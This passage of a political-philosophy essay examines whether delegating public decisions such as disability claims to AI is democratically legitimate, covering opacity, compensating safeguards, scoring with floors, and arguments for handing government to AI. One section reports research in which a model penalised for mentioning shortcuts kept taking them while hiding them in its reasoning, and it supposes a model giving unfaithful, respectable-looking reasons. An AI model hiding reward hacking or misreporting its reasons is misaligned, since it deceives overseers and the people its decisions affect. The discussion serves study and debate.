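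Each kind of opacity makes the others harder to deal with, but their causes differ. Parliament could end trade secrecy in benefits decisions by refusing to buy secret models. Training and independent testing could help ministers and caseworkers ask better questions. Only technical opacity comes from the model itself, and an agency can often avoid it by choosing a different model.

### Hidden motives and readable models

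A common reply is that human officials are opaque too. A caseworker may write "insufficient medical evidence" when she refused the claim because it was late on a Friday or because she disliked the claimant, and nobody can inspect her brain to find out. Beckman and his co-authors grant that some steps in human decisions never had an explanation. A police officer can recognise a driver from a licence photograph without being able to say how, and they think a roadside camera may do the same job without loss of publicity.

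The reply that human officials' minds are opaque too doesn't justify giving citizens only a score, because publicity requires a justification that others can test, whether or not it was the official's actual motive. If a caseworker writes that a claimant can walk 200 metres every day, the claimant can produce a doctor's letter showing that she can't, and a tribunal can overturn the refusal without knowing what else influenced the caseworker. A score of 57 gives her nothing to disprove. But the reply does lower the standard that AI has to meet, because it would be odd to demand a complete account of a model's internal workings when officials don't have to explain their brain processes as long as they give good reasons.

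Another reply is that agencies can use models that people understand. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues, in response to Danaher, that many systems use simple methods such as decision trees, which reach a result through a series of readable questions, and that there are promising ways to explain particular outputs of complex models. It acknowledges that readable models can be less accurate. Suppose a points system that fits on one page decides 92 percent of claims correctly and an opaque model decides 95 percent correctly. With 100,000 claims a year, choosing the points system means 3,000 more mistakes. But some of those mistakes will be easier to find and correct, because claimants can see how they lost points.

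Danaher doubts that readable models solve the problem. He thinks the companies and government bodies that benefit from opaque systems will resist giving them up. He also points out that a model a trained engineer can interpret may still baffle everyone else, leaving citizens and courts to rely on experts. This worry is reasonable for a complicated statistical model, but less so for a one-page scoring sheet whose points a claimant can add up herself.

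Factors that people can understand may still not be good reasons for a decision. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk distinguishes explaining an outcome (saying what caused it) from justifying it (defending it by some moral, political or legal standard). Suppose the agency tells the woman that two more hospital visits would have brought her score to 60. This explanation, which computer scientists call counterfactual, may be true and easy to understand, but it doesn't justify counting hospital visits for somebody whose illness keeps her in bed at home.

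Pamuk argues that governments should concentrate on justifying the system as a whole. Officials would have to defend the model's aims, how well its training serves them, and how its use distributes benefits and burdens across society. They can do this even when nobody can interpret the model's weights, and doing so reveals political choices that a list of factors may conceal. If the agency admitted that it had chosen the threshold of 60 to save money, voters could judge that reason. Even with this justification of the system, however, the woman would not know why it had refused her.

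Published principles for AI have the same limit. In constitutional AI, a method the company Anthropic developed, a model learns to follow a written list of principles. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, thinks such a list can open a system as a whole to public scrutiny, especially if the public helps write it, but does little to make individual decisions less opaque. A principle that the model should treat disabled people with respect would not answer the woman's question.

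Beckman and his co-authors propose a more lenient test than their three conditions suggest. Public authorities may legitimately use machine learning, they argue, if it is part of an institutional system that is itself public and based on reasons. The government must give accessible reasons for introducing the model, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use machine learning. On appeal, a tribunal would review the woman's file and write its own reasons. This is a sensible compromise for minor decisions, but people who never appeal get no individual reasons, though the original conditions entitled them to some. An agency that could give everyone a proper reason from the start would come closer to the ideal.

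### Whether opacity is wrong when no person is hiding anything

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disputes the moral basis of Danaher's argument. He accepts that opacity can make government illegitimate, but argues that it does so only because opaque government leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public. He argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense. The standards that theorists developed for human rulers therefore apply to algorithms with less force, and anyone who thinks that rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new basis for this belief.

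The first part of this argument is persuasive. Voters in a secret ballot make an important decision without giving reasons, and few people think this makes elections illegitimate. Voters don't owe one another an explanation. But a minister who refused benefit claims by secret memo would be acting wrongly, because she owes claimants an explanation and may be hiding favouritism. So opacity seems wrong when it denies people something they are entitled to.

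The second part has much less force against the benefits agency. The model may have no duty to explain itself to the woman, but the agency does, and it keeps that duty when it uses software to decide claims. Otherwise a government could escape its duties by automating them. A minister who decided claims by consulting an oracle could not defend the decisions by saying that oracles have no duty to explain themselves. Delegation in the strict sense requires a person or public body to keep authority over the model, and as long as one does, the duty applies to them.

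Volkov's argument fits a full handover better, since perhaps no human would then take responsibility for the AI's decisions. But the need for publicity may not depend on the decision-maker's duties. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that governing power itself must be open to public knowledge and challenge. If he is right, this requirement applies to anything that governs people. Even if he is wrong, a handover would leave citizens with nobody who owed them reasons. That is a serious democratic complaint, though it is closer to the argument from self-rule. Volkov claims to have shown only that opacity is not the fundamental reason why rule by algorithm would be illegitimate, not that such rule would be legitimate.

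### AI that writes out its reasons

The debate about opacity began with systems that produce a score or a category. A current language model can write the woman a letter in plain English. The letter might cite the phrase "substantially reduced functional capacity", list the evidence that she can walk 200 metres, and explain why the model gave more weight to one doctor's report than to another's. The model could also answer her questions. This letter seems to meet the conditions Beckman and his co-authors set better than many letters from human caseworkers do.

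She could also ask her own AI assistant to go through the decision with her. Danaher anticipated this and objected that people would come to defer to their assistants instead of understanding anything themselves. This risk is real, but it depends on what she asks. If the assistant tells her that the letter ignores a nurse's note about her bad days, she can look for the note and check whether the letter ignores it.

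The harder problem is whether the written reasons reflect what produced the decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this reasoning "faithful" when it matches what drove the answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence that training can make reasoning less faithful. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any model it released, that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

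The penalty made the model mention shortcuts less without making it take fewer. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent over the run, while signs of them in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

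This was one small run, and it did not involve benefits decisions. Even at the end, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was informative, though unreliable. But an agency could easily create the same kind of pressure. If it trained a model to write refusals that tribunals upheld, the model might learn to give respectable reasons while still basing its decisions on hospital visits.

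An unfaithful reason does more harm across many cases than in a single one. The woman can still show that she can't walk 200 metres, whatever led the model to refuse her. But suppose the model tends to refuse people with foreign names and always finds something in the file to justify it. Every letter might look fine, and no individual claimant could discover the pattern.

An auditor could check whether a model's written reasons are faithful by giving it ten thousand files twice, with only the names changed. If the decisions changed and the written reasons didn't mention names, the reasons were unfaithful. Nobody could run this test on a caseworker, who would remember the files and probably guess what the auditor was doing. In this respect software can be easier to examine than people, provided that the law gives auditors access and the model behaves the same way in the test as in actual use.

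Most of the objection is therefore about how governments build and buy AI, and better technology and law could remove that part of it. A parliament that wants reasons citizens can examine now can use written rules for simple claims and forbid agencies to refuse anyone because of an unexplained score. It can allow language models to write decisions if the reasons are specific enough to check and the models pass tests for hidden patterns. Some of today's systems would fail these requirements, but that doesn't make automated decisions inherently undemocratic.

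The objection would be permanent if an AI system had good reasons that no human could follow, however well they were explained. This is unlikely to matter for disability benefit, because a parliament of ordinary people wrote the statute and ordinary people have to be able to apply it. It could matter for economic or energy policy, where citizens could decide to trust the system based on its record but could not examine its reasons. A more capable system might have more reasons that people could not follow. A democracy that insisted on publicity would have to limit the system to reasons people could understand, and accept worse results when nobody could explain the best policy to them.

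## The view that the loss is one of degree and can be offset

Someone can accept that delegating decisions to AI takes something from citizens and still think that a government can give enough back. If a model refuses disability claims, the state can pay for a lawyer at every appeal. If the model applies a threshold that no minister chose, parliament can vote on the threshold every year. On this view, a delegation is democratically acceptable when the safeguards and powers that come with it make up for the ones it weakens. This way of judging delegations, rebalancing, rests on two claims:

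1. Democratic control over a decision comes in degrees, so a delegation can reduce it without ending it.
2. A gain in democratic control in one place can make up for a loss in another.

The claim that the loss is one of degree is hard to deny. A parliament that chooses the threshold, reviews it every year and can question the engineers has more control over disability claims than one that chose it once and never reviewed it. Both have more control than a parliament that let the supplier choose.

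Even if the loss is one of degree, it doesn't follow that it can be offset. A criminal trial can be more or less fair, but an excellent interpreter does not make up for a bribed judge. Someone who agrees with Schmidt that good procedure cannot make up for missing participation could accept that the benefits model leaves voters with some control, and still think that a new appeals tribunal restores none of what they lost.

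A government can offset a loss by repairing it or by trading something else for it. Suppose a model's decisions no longer come with reasons. Parliament could repair the loss by requiring a caseworker to write to everyone who is refused and explain why. It could instead set up a citizens' panel to oversee the model, a trade that gives the public some influence but leaves claimants without reasons. Few people object to repairs, so the dispute over whether the loss can be offset is mostly about trades.

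### Who holds the view

Nobody seems to have combined the two claims into a test for delegating public decisions to AI. The parts come from different authors, the oldest from work on independent agencies, such as central banks and regulators, which governments deliberately insulate from elections.

Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist who studied European regulators in the 1990s, argued that an agency can be under control even though no single body controls it. A statute limits its task, it must give reasons for its decisions, courts can review them, and interest groups and the press watch it. Together these constraints largely replace a minister's orders, which is close to the second claim, that the loss can be offset. But Majone applied this argument to policies that aim to make society as a whole better off, and wanted elected politicians to keep decisions that take from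 some people to give to others. By that test, an agency could process disability claims, but elected politicians would have to decide how generous the benefit should be.

The American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik defended the European Union in 2002 by comparing it with real democracies instead of an ideal one. He pointed out that national governments also insulate central banks and courts from elections, and that EU officials face checks from national governments, the European Parliament and judges. His argument implies that a model deciding benefits claims should only have to match actual caseworkers, who are sometimes rushed and inconsistent.

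Pettit offers the best theoretical support for the second claim, that the loss can be offset. He thinks citizens control government in two ways, as authors when they vote and as editors when they contest what officials have done. Voters don't directly control a commission that draws electoral boundaries, but it may serve them better than politicians with seats to protect, provided that people can challenge its maps. Citizens who lose control as authors can therefore regain at least part of it as editors.

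Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets stricter requirements in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argues that legislators should give power to an independent agency only if they can set it a clear goal that others can monitor, society's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled, and the agency won't have to make big choices about who gains and who loses. He also wants agencies to publish the principles they work by and explain themselves in public. The first three requirements are conditions for delegating at all, so good public hearings don't make up for a goal that society hasn't settled.

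All four wrote about institutions that people run. Among writers on software, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and Albert Meijer, two Dutch scholars of public administration, come nearest to a rebalancing view. In 2022 they sorted the threats from algorithmic decisions into threats to input, throughput and output legitimacy. They argued that no single remedy deals with all of them and that governments need a calibrated combination, including legal structures, civic participation and closer monitoring of the systems. This is good advice, but matching remedies to threats repairs each loss rather than offsetting it with a gain elsewhere. One can follow the advice without believing that excellent monitoring makes up for a lack of participation.

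Eva Erman agrees that the loss is one of degree but thinks it can be offset only up to a point. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Problem of Democratic Legitimacy in the Relocation of Discretion*, she sets three conditions for legitimacy: political equality, democratic agency and accountability. She argues that automation moves discretion from front-line officials to people further up, who design and run the system, and that this may weaken the chain between citizens and the people who make public decisions. In *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy*, she shares Furendal's view that governments can automate routine decisions more freely than ones that involve value judgements, which might call for more deliberation and public engagement. So safeguards should grow with the stakes, but she doesn't think any amount of them would let a government hand decisions that involve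 value judgements over to machine learning completely.

The essayist Scott Alexander, whose *Against Against Handover* set off much of the public dispute in October 2026, argues from different premises. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, Alexander thinks people should keep putting human interests first, but that putting AIs in control may serve those interests best if the AIs are aligned, meaning that they reliably want what is good for people. Parekh illustrates Alexander's five possible arrangements as stops on a slider that runs from human control to "God", which fits well with the claim that the loss is one of degree. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Alexander as saying that he would rather let a godlike and fully aligned AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Under this arrangement, citizens get no new democratic power in return for what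 they give up. The case for it is that they would live well, which is a defence by results and doesn't need the claim that the loss can be offset. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or where most people's consent would come in.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, combines the first claim with pessimism about the largest delegations. He writes that AIs will of course hold some decision-making power, as the AI writing his code already does. But he says that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad as one.

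### Losses, measures and what remains

A parliament can use rebalancing as a test by identifying what the delegation weakens, naming a compensating measure for each loss, and then judging what remains.

*Framework for Democratic AI Governance* (Ojanen, Björk and colleagues, 2026), a report from an EU-funded project, lists six pillars of democracy that can serve as a checklist for the losses: participation, freedom, equality, knowledge, transparency and the rule of law. The benefits model weakens participation if no representative chose its threshold, transparency if claimants get only a score, and the rule of law if officials stop using the discretion that the statute gives them. It could also weaken knowledge, which is easier to overlook. A caseworker who meets forty claimants a week notices when the rule treats some of them absurdly, and she may tell her manager. The model might, however,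 improve equality.

Ojanen and colleagues warn that the pillars overlap, so a careless assessor could count one improvement several times. For example, publishing the threshold helps transparency, knowledge and participation, but is only one measure. They also argue that safeguards should cover a system's design, data and development as well as its use, because otherwise private companies will make choices that matter to democracy. Erman has a related worry, because she expects a handful of multinational companies to develop most of the AI that governments use, for a world market, while each government applies it under its own laws. A disability model could then carry over assumptions about work or family care from a country whose parliament did not pass the act being applied.

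A compensating measure has to address the particular loss. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems of automated decision-making?* argues that governments treat the problems of automated decisions mainly as a lack of information that explanations can fix, and so neglect questions about power, oversight, data and who is involved. For example, publishing a model's code does not help a parliament that wants to change the model's threshold but has no contractual right to do so.

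Better performance doesn't count as a compensating measure either. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) treat legitimacy as the question of why the people who control an automated system are entitled to make its decisions. Halving the waiting time for a decision is a good reason to use a model, but it doesn't give anyone back a say in the decision or a reason for it.

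Some measures strengthen citizens instead of restraining the system. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that people could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their earlier statements. Such checks now take time and expertise. A disability charity with three employees could use an agent to review everything a minister had said about the model's errors. That would help voters hold the minister to account, though it would do little for somebody whose claim the model had just refused.

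Even with offsetting measures in place, small losses of democratic control can build up if parliament compares each new arrangement only with the one just before it. Five reforms in a row might each pass because they weaken control only slightly, although nobody would have accepted all five at once. Parliament should therefore also compare each new arrangement with how things stood before the first delegation. And it should judge offsetting measures by what they do in practice, since a right of appeal that nobody uses offsets very little.

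### Grading a compensating measure

Governments tend to describe compensating measures in flattering terms. "We will involve citizens" could mean an online survey or a binding vote. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale that separates these cases. Their Democracy Levels grade how much power a "unilateral authority", meaning a body that can decide matters within its remit without anybody's approval, has passed to a democratic process such as a citizens' assembly. They took the idea partly from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Applied to a benefits agency that sets the model's threshold, the levels would look like this:

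- Level 0: the agency chooses the threshold alone.
- Level 1: the agency asks a panel of randomly selected citizens and does what it likes with the answer.
- Level 2: the panel specifies a threshold, which takes effect unless the agency amends or vetoes it through a procedure fixed in advance.
- Level 3: the panel's threshold is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the panel's remit.
- Level 4: a binding panel meets automatically when some condition arises, such as a 10 percent rise in refusals.
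- Level 5: democratic bodies, checking one another, also decide when panels meet and how they work.

Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately. They ask, among other things, whether the participants represent the population, whether they know enough and have time to deliberate, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the authority can legally bind itself to the result. A process can have a lot of power and still be of poor quality. They place Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, though it was not designed to represent the public. The board reaches only level 1 on Meta's wider policies, where its advice is not binding. Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI model, which was arguably also level 1. The company used one of the resulting clauses to train a model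 that it released.

These grades would be useful in the second step. A minister who says that a citizens' panel makes up for parliament's lost influence would have to say whether the panel is at level 1 or level 3, because the two differ greatly in value. Ovadya and colleagues also think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision has large effects on third parties who cannot easily opt out. Disability claimants fit that description, because they usually have no other state to apply to.

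However, the grades can only partly show whether the loss has been offset. They measure how much power moves from a unilateral authority to a democratic process, but delegation to AI moves power from elected people and their officials to software, and the scale has no level for that. A binding panel may even take power from an elected parliament, which Lafont would count as another loss. The levels also only rank transfers of power. Level 4 transfers more than level 2, but not necessarily twice as much, so the levels can't be added together. Even a level 5 panel would not tell the woman with multiple sclerosis why the model gave her 57.

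Ovadya and colleagues also warn against giving more power to a process that is deficient in some respect, because the authority may then have to carry out a badly made decision. They use their quality assessments to ask which qualities are the bottleneck, rather than adding the grades together. This matters for rebalancing because improving one quality may not make up for a deficiency in another. If a panel on disability benefit has no disabled members, for example, giving the existing members better briefing papers doesn't remove the bottleneck.

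### Adding up scores, with and without floors

Suppose a parliament is comparing four ways to decide disability claims. In the first, caseworkers decide. In the second, an AI model decides, with no new safeguards. The other two add safeguards to the model. Under package A, parliament votes on the threshold every year, an independent auditor tests the model, and anyone who appeals gets a free lawyer and a fresh decision from a human tribunal. But refused claimants get only their score unless they appeal. Under package B, every refusal comes with written reasons that cite the evidence in the file. Parliament approves the threshold once, at the start, and claimants can appeal but have to find their own lawyers.

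The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10. The weights show how much each democratic good matters to this imaginary parliament.

| Democratic good (invented scores) | Weight | Caseworkers | Model alone | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected control of the rule | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Reasons for the claimant | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Effective appeal | 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
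| Equal treatment of similar claims | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Weighted sum, out of 100 | | 59 | 33 | 67 | 64 |
| Every score at least 4? | | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The weighted sum multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Caseworkers score 18 + 21 + 12 + 8 = 59. The model alone scores 33, so delegation by itself does serious damage. Both packages more than offset this damage, and package A scores highest.

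Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain elsewhere can offset the loss of any one of these goods. An arrangement that never gave claimants reasons but scored perfectly on everything else would total 70, more than any of the four. Someone who thinks people are entitled to reasons will find this hard to accept.

A floor is a minimum level of some good, and no gain elsewhere can make up for falling below it. If parliament requires at least 4 on every row, package A fails because it gets only 2 for reasons. The weighted sum therefore picks package A, while the rule with floors picks package B. In this example the floor gives the better answer. A refused claimant who has only a score can't tell whether the model missed something, so she can't tell whether an appeal is worth the trouble. The free lawyer doesn't help people who give up at that point. Package A resembles the compromise that Beckman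 and his co-authors would allow, and has the same weakness.

Floors apply to human decision-makers too. The caseworkers scored 4 for equal treatment. If parliament raised the floor to 5, they would fall below it and package B would be the only acceptable arrangement. A parliament that set floors only for AI would have to explain why it tolerates the same defect in people.

A parliament could also choose a rule between these two, such as multiplying the scores instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents, so that a very low score on one good pulls the whole result down. The United Nations has calculated its Human Development Index by multiplication since 2010, so that a country can't so easily make up for poor health with high income. With the same invented scores and weights, this method gives package B 6.4 out of 10, caseworkers 5.8 and package A 5.6. Package A is then slightly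 worse than not delegating, though no single score disqualifies it. Multiplying avoids the main awkwardness of floors, where a score of 3.9 rules an arrangement out and 4.0 does not.

Floors also give no guidance when every option is below them. If claimants already wait three years for a hearing and the model would cut that to one year, both options may be unacceptable, but the model is plainly better. It would be foolish to reject it because it falls below the floor. Parliament could allow it temporarily while looking for an arrangement that reaches the floor.

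Rebalancing has the least to offer when an AI system chooses aims, such as how generously the state supports disabled people compared with schools and defence. Citizens would then lose the choice itself. To restore it, parliament would have to make the choice or be truly free to reject the system's, and the system would then only be giving advice. The alternative is a trade in which citizens get, for example, more auditors and better appeals, and the AI gets the power to set the country's priorities. Someone who requires a minimum level of citizen control over aims must refuse that trade, as would someone who thinks citizens must decide for themselves. Someone who relies only on a weighted sum could accept it if the other scores were high enough. But those scores would depend on courts, auditors and panels working in a society whose direction the AI set, so it is doubtful that the scores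 would stay high.

### Whether anyone can do the weighing

A critic may rightly say that the totals in the table are meaningless, because no unit measures both a voter's influence over a threshold and a claimant's reasons for a refusal. The totals also look far more exact than the judgements behind them. But parliament can sometimes compare arrangements without adding anything. Package B is at least as good as the model alone on every row and better on three, so it is better whatever the weights are. Parliament can also set floors without a common unit, since each floor concerns a single good.

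Package B and the caseworkers are harder to compare. Claimants would get slightly worse reasons but a somewhat better appeal, and the agency would treat similar claims more consistently. Parliament has to decide whether this exchange is worth making, and it can do so in words, as it does when it chooses between a hospital and a school. Democratic goods conflict in other areas too. Ojanen and colleagues point out that letting anyone download an advanced AI model makes it easier for outsiders to examine the model but also to misuse it to spread disinformation, while restricting access may concentrate power in a few companies. A government still has to choose, even if openness and safety have no common unit. The critic has shown that parliament should distrust the arithmetic, but hasn't shown that it should stop comparing the options.

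The complaint of the person whom the model wrongly refuses is more damaging. When parliament starts to vote on the threshold every year, the woman with multiple sclerosis gains influence only as one voter among millions. She no longer gets a reason for her refusal, and she may have lost the money she lives on. The gain is spread across the whole public while the loss falls on her, so it is misleading to say that the vote compensates her. John Rawls made a similar objection to utilitarianism in 1971, arguing that adding up everyone's welfare treats society as though it were one person, who can sensibly accept a pain today for a greater pleasure tomorrow.

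A defender of rebalancing can rightly answer that caseworkers also refuse people wrongly, and that no arrangement could guarantee a claimant a correct decision. But an arrangement can give her a fair chance to correct a wrong one: reasons specific enough to dispute, a hearing before someone with the power to reverse the refusal, and the money she should have had. These have to go to her personally. A public measure, such as a vote on the threshold, can repair a loss that the public suffered, but a loss that falls on individuals calls for a repair that reaches them.

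This also means that parliament should set floors that apply to each claimant, not to the average. If nine out of ten refused claimants got perfect reasons and the tenth got none, the average score for reasons would be 9 out of 10, far above the floor. The people with no reasons might well be those with unusual or fluctuating conditions, whose files the model handles worst, and a floor on the average would not protect them. A floor for each claimant is more expensive to meet, and some governments will find that it uses up much of what they hoped to save by automating.

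The result also depends on who chooses the weights. Suppose the minister wants to save money and gives equal treatment a weight of 7 and the other three goods a weight of 1 each. With the same invented scores, the caseworkers now get 47 and the model alone gets 57. The minister can then announce that the delegation has made the system more democratic, without having added any safeguard. If the agency also scores its own appeals procedure, she has even more control over the result. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* notes that even deciding on acceptable error rates involves important value judgements, so she cannot leave the choice of weights to technical staff either.

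Companies have a similar advantage when they consult the public about their own AI. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises proposals for public deliberation whose results would bind OpenAI only if OpenAI chose to be bound. It argues that real democracy is a struggle over power and resources, and that democracy can moderate this struggle but not replace it with disinterested debate. If that is right, no amount of thought will produce neutral weights for the benefits model. Disabled people's organisations, the treasury, the agency's staff and the supplier all want different weights, and the result will depend partly on how much power each has.

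Parliament can reduce the problem without eliminating it. It can set the weights and floors by statute before anyone knows how the model will score, and give the scoring to a body that the minister doesn't control. Whatever the weights, the model alone fails the floors for elected control and reason-giving, so the minister would have to change the floors, which is harder to do quietly. Someone still has to choose the floors, and someone has to decide who makes that choice. In a democracy this regress ends, imperfectly, with legislators whom voters can remove.

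If legislators asked the same AI system to recommend the weights, or relied on its supplier for the scores, they would be delegating the judgement about whether to delegate, and no compensating measure would be independent of the system it was supposed to balance. A parliament that wants to offset the loss must therefore choose the weights and floors itself, however much else it delegates.

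## The view that better results can justify delegation

Offsetting a loss of democratic control makes sense only if that control was valuable, and some defenders of AI government think it was valuable only for its results. In their view, people need a state to provide safe streets, clean water and fair courts, and elections are a tolerable way to get these things. If AI could provide them better, citizens who insisted on governing themselves would have worse lives as a result.

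In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander treats the state as a service provider and argues that automating it is no different in principle from automating other services. When a city replaces its train drivers with software, passengers can complain about late or unsafe trains, but hardly anyone thinks they have a right to a human driver. Alexander's argument implies that replacing ministers with AI would be much the same.

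Alexander's case for handover appeals to human interests, so it would fail if people lived worse under AI. As Parekh explains, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the idea that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even if it overrides their interests.

There is some evidence that elections reward bad policy. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent preparing for one. Yet the researchers estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. A president who wants to win therefore has a reason to spend too little on flood defences and heavily on relief after a flood. An AI system that never faced voters wouldn't have this electoral incentive to neglect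 preparation.

Each citizen may also seem to give up little. One vote almost never decides a national election, and a voter can't verify that hers affected any particular policy. She might reasonably give it up in return for better protection from flooding.

The philosopher Joseph Raz developed a theory of authority that gives this reasoning a firmer basis. On his account, an authority is legitimate for a person if she would do better at what she already has reason to do by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a captain who has reason to avoid rocks should follow a harbour pilot's instructions if doing so makes her less likely to hit them. Raz adds that the matter must not be one where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, as it is for most people when choosing a husband or wife. Those who think deciding for oneself is also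 more important in setting a country's aims will side with Innerarity, while those who think deciding correctly is more important there will side with Alexander.

### Alexander's five arrangements

Alexander considers five ways of putting AI in control, ranging from limited guardianship to full discretion. Parekh lists them as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

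The names suggest how much each arrangement would leave to people. Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic, and its army later saw itself as the guardian of his secular state and removed several elected governments. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave ordinary politics alone and step in when politicians threatened the constitution. President Claude, named after Anthropic's model, puts an AI in a familiar office, and a parliament of angels suggests several AIs that must decide together. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state does little beyond protecting people from violence, theft and fraud, whereas "God" would decide where society goes.

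An AI with a narrow task doesn't necessarily leave citizens in control. Turkey's generals decided for themselves what counted as a threat to the republic, and so had the last word on much more than the constitution. An AI guardian that nobody could overrule would be in the same position, even if it intervened only once in thirty years. A President Claude would make far more decisions, but citizens might keep more control over it if they could vote it out. How much the AI decides and who can overrule it both matter for democracy, and a single scale from less AI power to more can hide the second.

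Teslo reads Alexander, with some hesitation, as favouring the last arrangement. Alexander suggests prompting a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit", provided that people have first determined to their own satisfaction that it is fully aligned. The case for delegation depends mostly on that condition. If the AI is far wiser than any government and reliably acts for people's good, keeping control looks like vanity. But Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that it meets this standard. It is also unclear who would have to be satisfied, since the engineers who tested the system might be convinced while most of the people it would govern were not.

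Parekh questions a different assumption, that one or two AIs would run things. He expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people. There might then be no single system to hand society over to, but somebody would still have to settle conflicts between the people the AIs worked for.

### Versions that leave people in charge of the aims

Academic defenders of AI government tend to ask for less than Alexander does. Some legal scholars start from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. They deny that governments must choose between technology and periodic voting, and they judge algorithmic government partly by how well it protects fundamental rights.

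Including rights among the results makes the defence much more plausible. A system that raised average incomes by flooding a valley without compensating its residents would then fail, however large the gain. But rights conflict, and somebody has to decide what they require when they do. The AI no longer has full discretion if human judges decide, but if it makes the decision itself, people have to trust it to judge its own results.

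Output legitimacy also depends on elections more than these defenders may like. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Scharpf counted elections among the mechanisms that produce it, along with independent experts and negotiation between organised interests. Politicians who fear defeat have a reason to serve the public. An aligned AI would serve the public without that incentive, but a badly aligned one would need it. Software also doesn't guarantee good results. In *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2022), Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer find that algorithmic decisions challenge output legitimacy as well as the other two kinds. Australia's pension software, for example, paid billions of dollars wrongly in three years.

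In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the Norwegian political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra assumes that AI has become better than people at forming policy and asks whether political theory gives any reason to refuse its rule. He considers the objections that people are political by nature, that legitimacy requires participation, that machines aren't moral beings, and that AI government would lack transparency and accountability. He concludes that none of these justifies rejecting AI rule if people keep control of society's direction and fundamental goals and there are mechanisms for control and backup. He also thinks such a system could in theory give people better ways to participate.

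With that proviso, Sætra is closer to Innerarity than to Alexander. Sætra and Innerarity would both leave the aims to people, but they disagree about all the decisions that follow from those aims. On those decisions, Sætra's position has an attraction that Alexander's lacks, because citizens could judge the AI by goals they had set themselves. Suppose a parliament tells an AI system to halve the number of homes that flood each decade, within a fixed budget, and leaves the method to it. If the number doesn't fall, parliament knows the system has failed.

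However, choosing methods also involves choosing aims. The cheapest way for the system to meet the target might be to move three fishing villages inland, which parliament had never considered. If parliament forbade that, the next cheapest plan might drain a nature reserve. After enough such corrections, parliament would be making flood policy again, with the system as an expert adviser. If it made no corrections, it would have controlled little beyond the target.

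Another academic argument begins with doubts about elections. The American philosopher Alex Guerrero thinks voters know too little to hold politicians to account, so powerful interests capture the people voters elect. He favours lottocracy, in which each panel of randomly chosen citizens legislates on a single subject after hearing from experts. The philosopher Joe Slater has brought AI into this debate. If an unelected panel can legislate legitimately, elections can't be what makes laws legitimate, and an AI system that is better informed and harder to bribe may seem able to legislate legitimately too.

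This comparison supports delegating decisions to AI less than it first appears to. A lottery gives every citizen the same chance of a seat, so citizens still take turns governing one another, whereas no citizen gets a turn when an AI governs. Someone attracted to lottocracy would do better to use AI as an adviser and leave the decision to the panel. Randomly chosen people usually know little about flood engineering, and a model could explain the evidence to them, answer their questions for as long as they liked and work out what each of their ideas would cost.

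### Knowing better and having the right to rule

The best-known objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, comes from the American philosopher David Estlund. His *Democratic Authority* (2008) breaks the case for epistocracy into the claims that political decisions can be better or worse by a standard that doesn't depend on who makes them, that a few people know that standard better than everyone else, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. Estlund is willing to grant the first two claims but thinks the third doesn't follow from them. He answers the expert who claims authority, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor may know that her neighbour should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to confiscate his cigarettes.

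Estlund argues instead that nobody may exercise political power over others without a justification acceptable from every qualified (roughly, reasonable) point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise. If someone proposed giving power to the educated, for example, others might suspect that educated people share biases nobody has yet detected. Estlund also thinks a democratic procedure has to do better than chance at finding good decisions, but it doesn't have to do better than every alternative, because some alternatives can't be justified to everyone they would govern.

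The easiest answer for defenders of AI is that Estlund's question applies to majorities too. When 51 percent of voters impose a tax on the other 49 percent, someone in the minority can ask what makes the majority boss. Estlund replies that majority rule doesn't rank anyone's judgement above anyone else's, so a reasonable person has less ground for rejecting it. This is a good reply when the alternative is a council of professors, but a weaker one when the alternative is AI, because delegating to AI would rank every citizen's judgement below a machine's without ranking any citizen's below another's.

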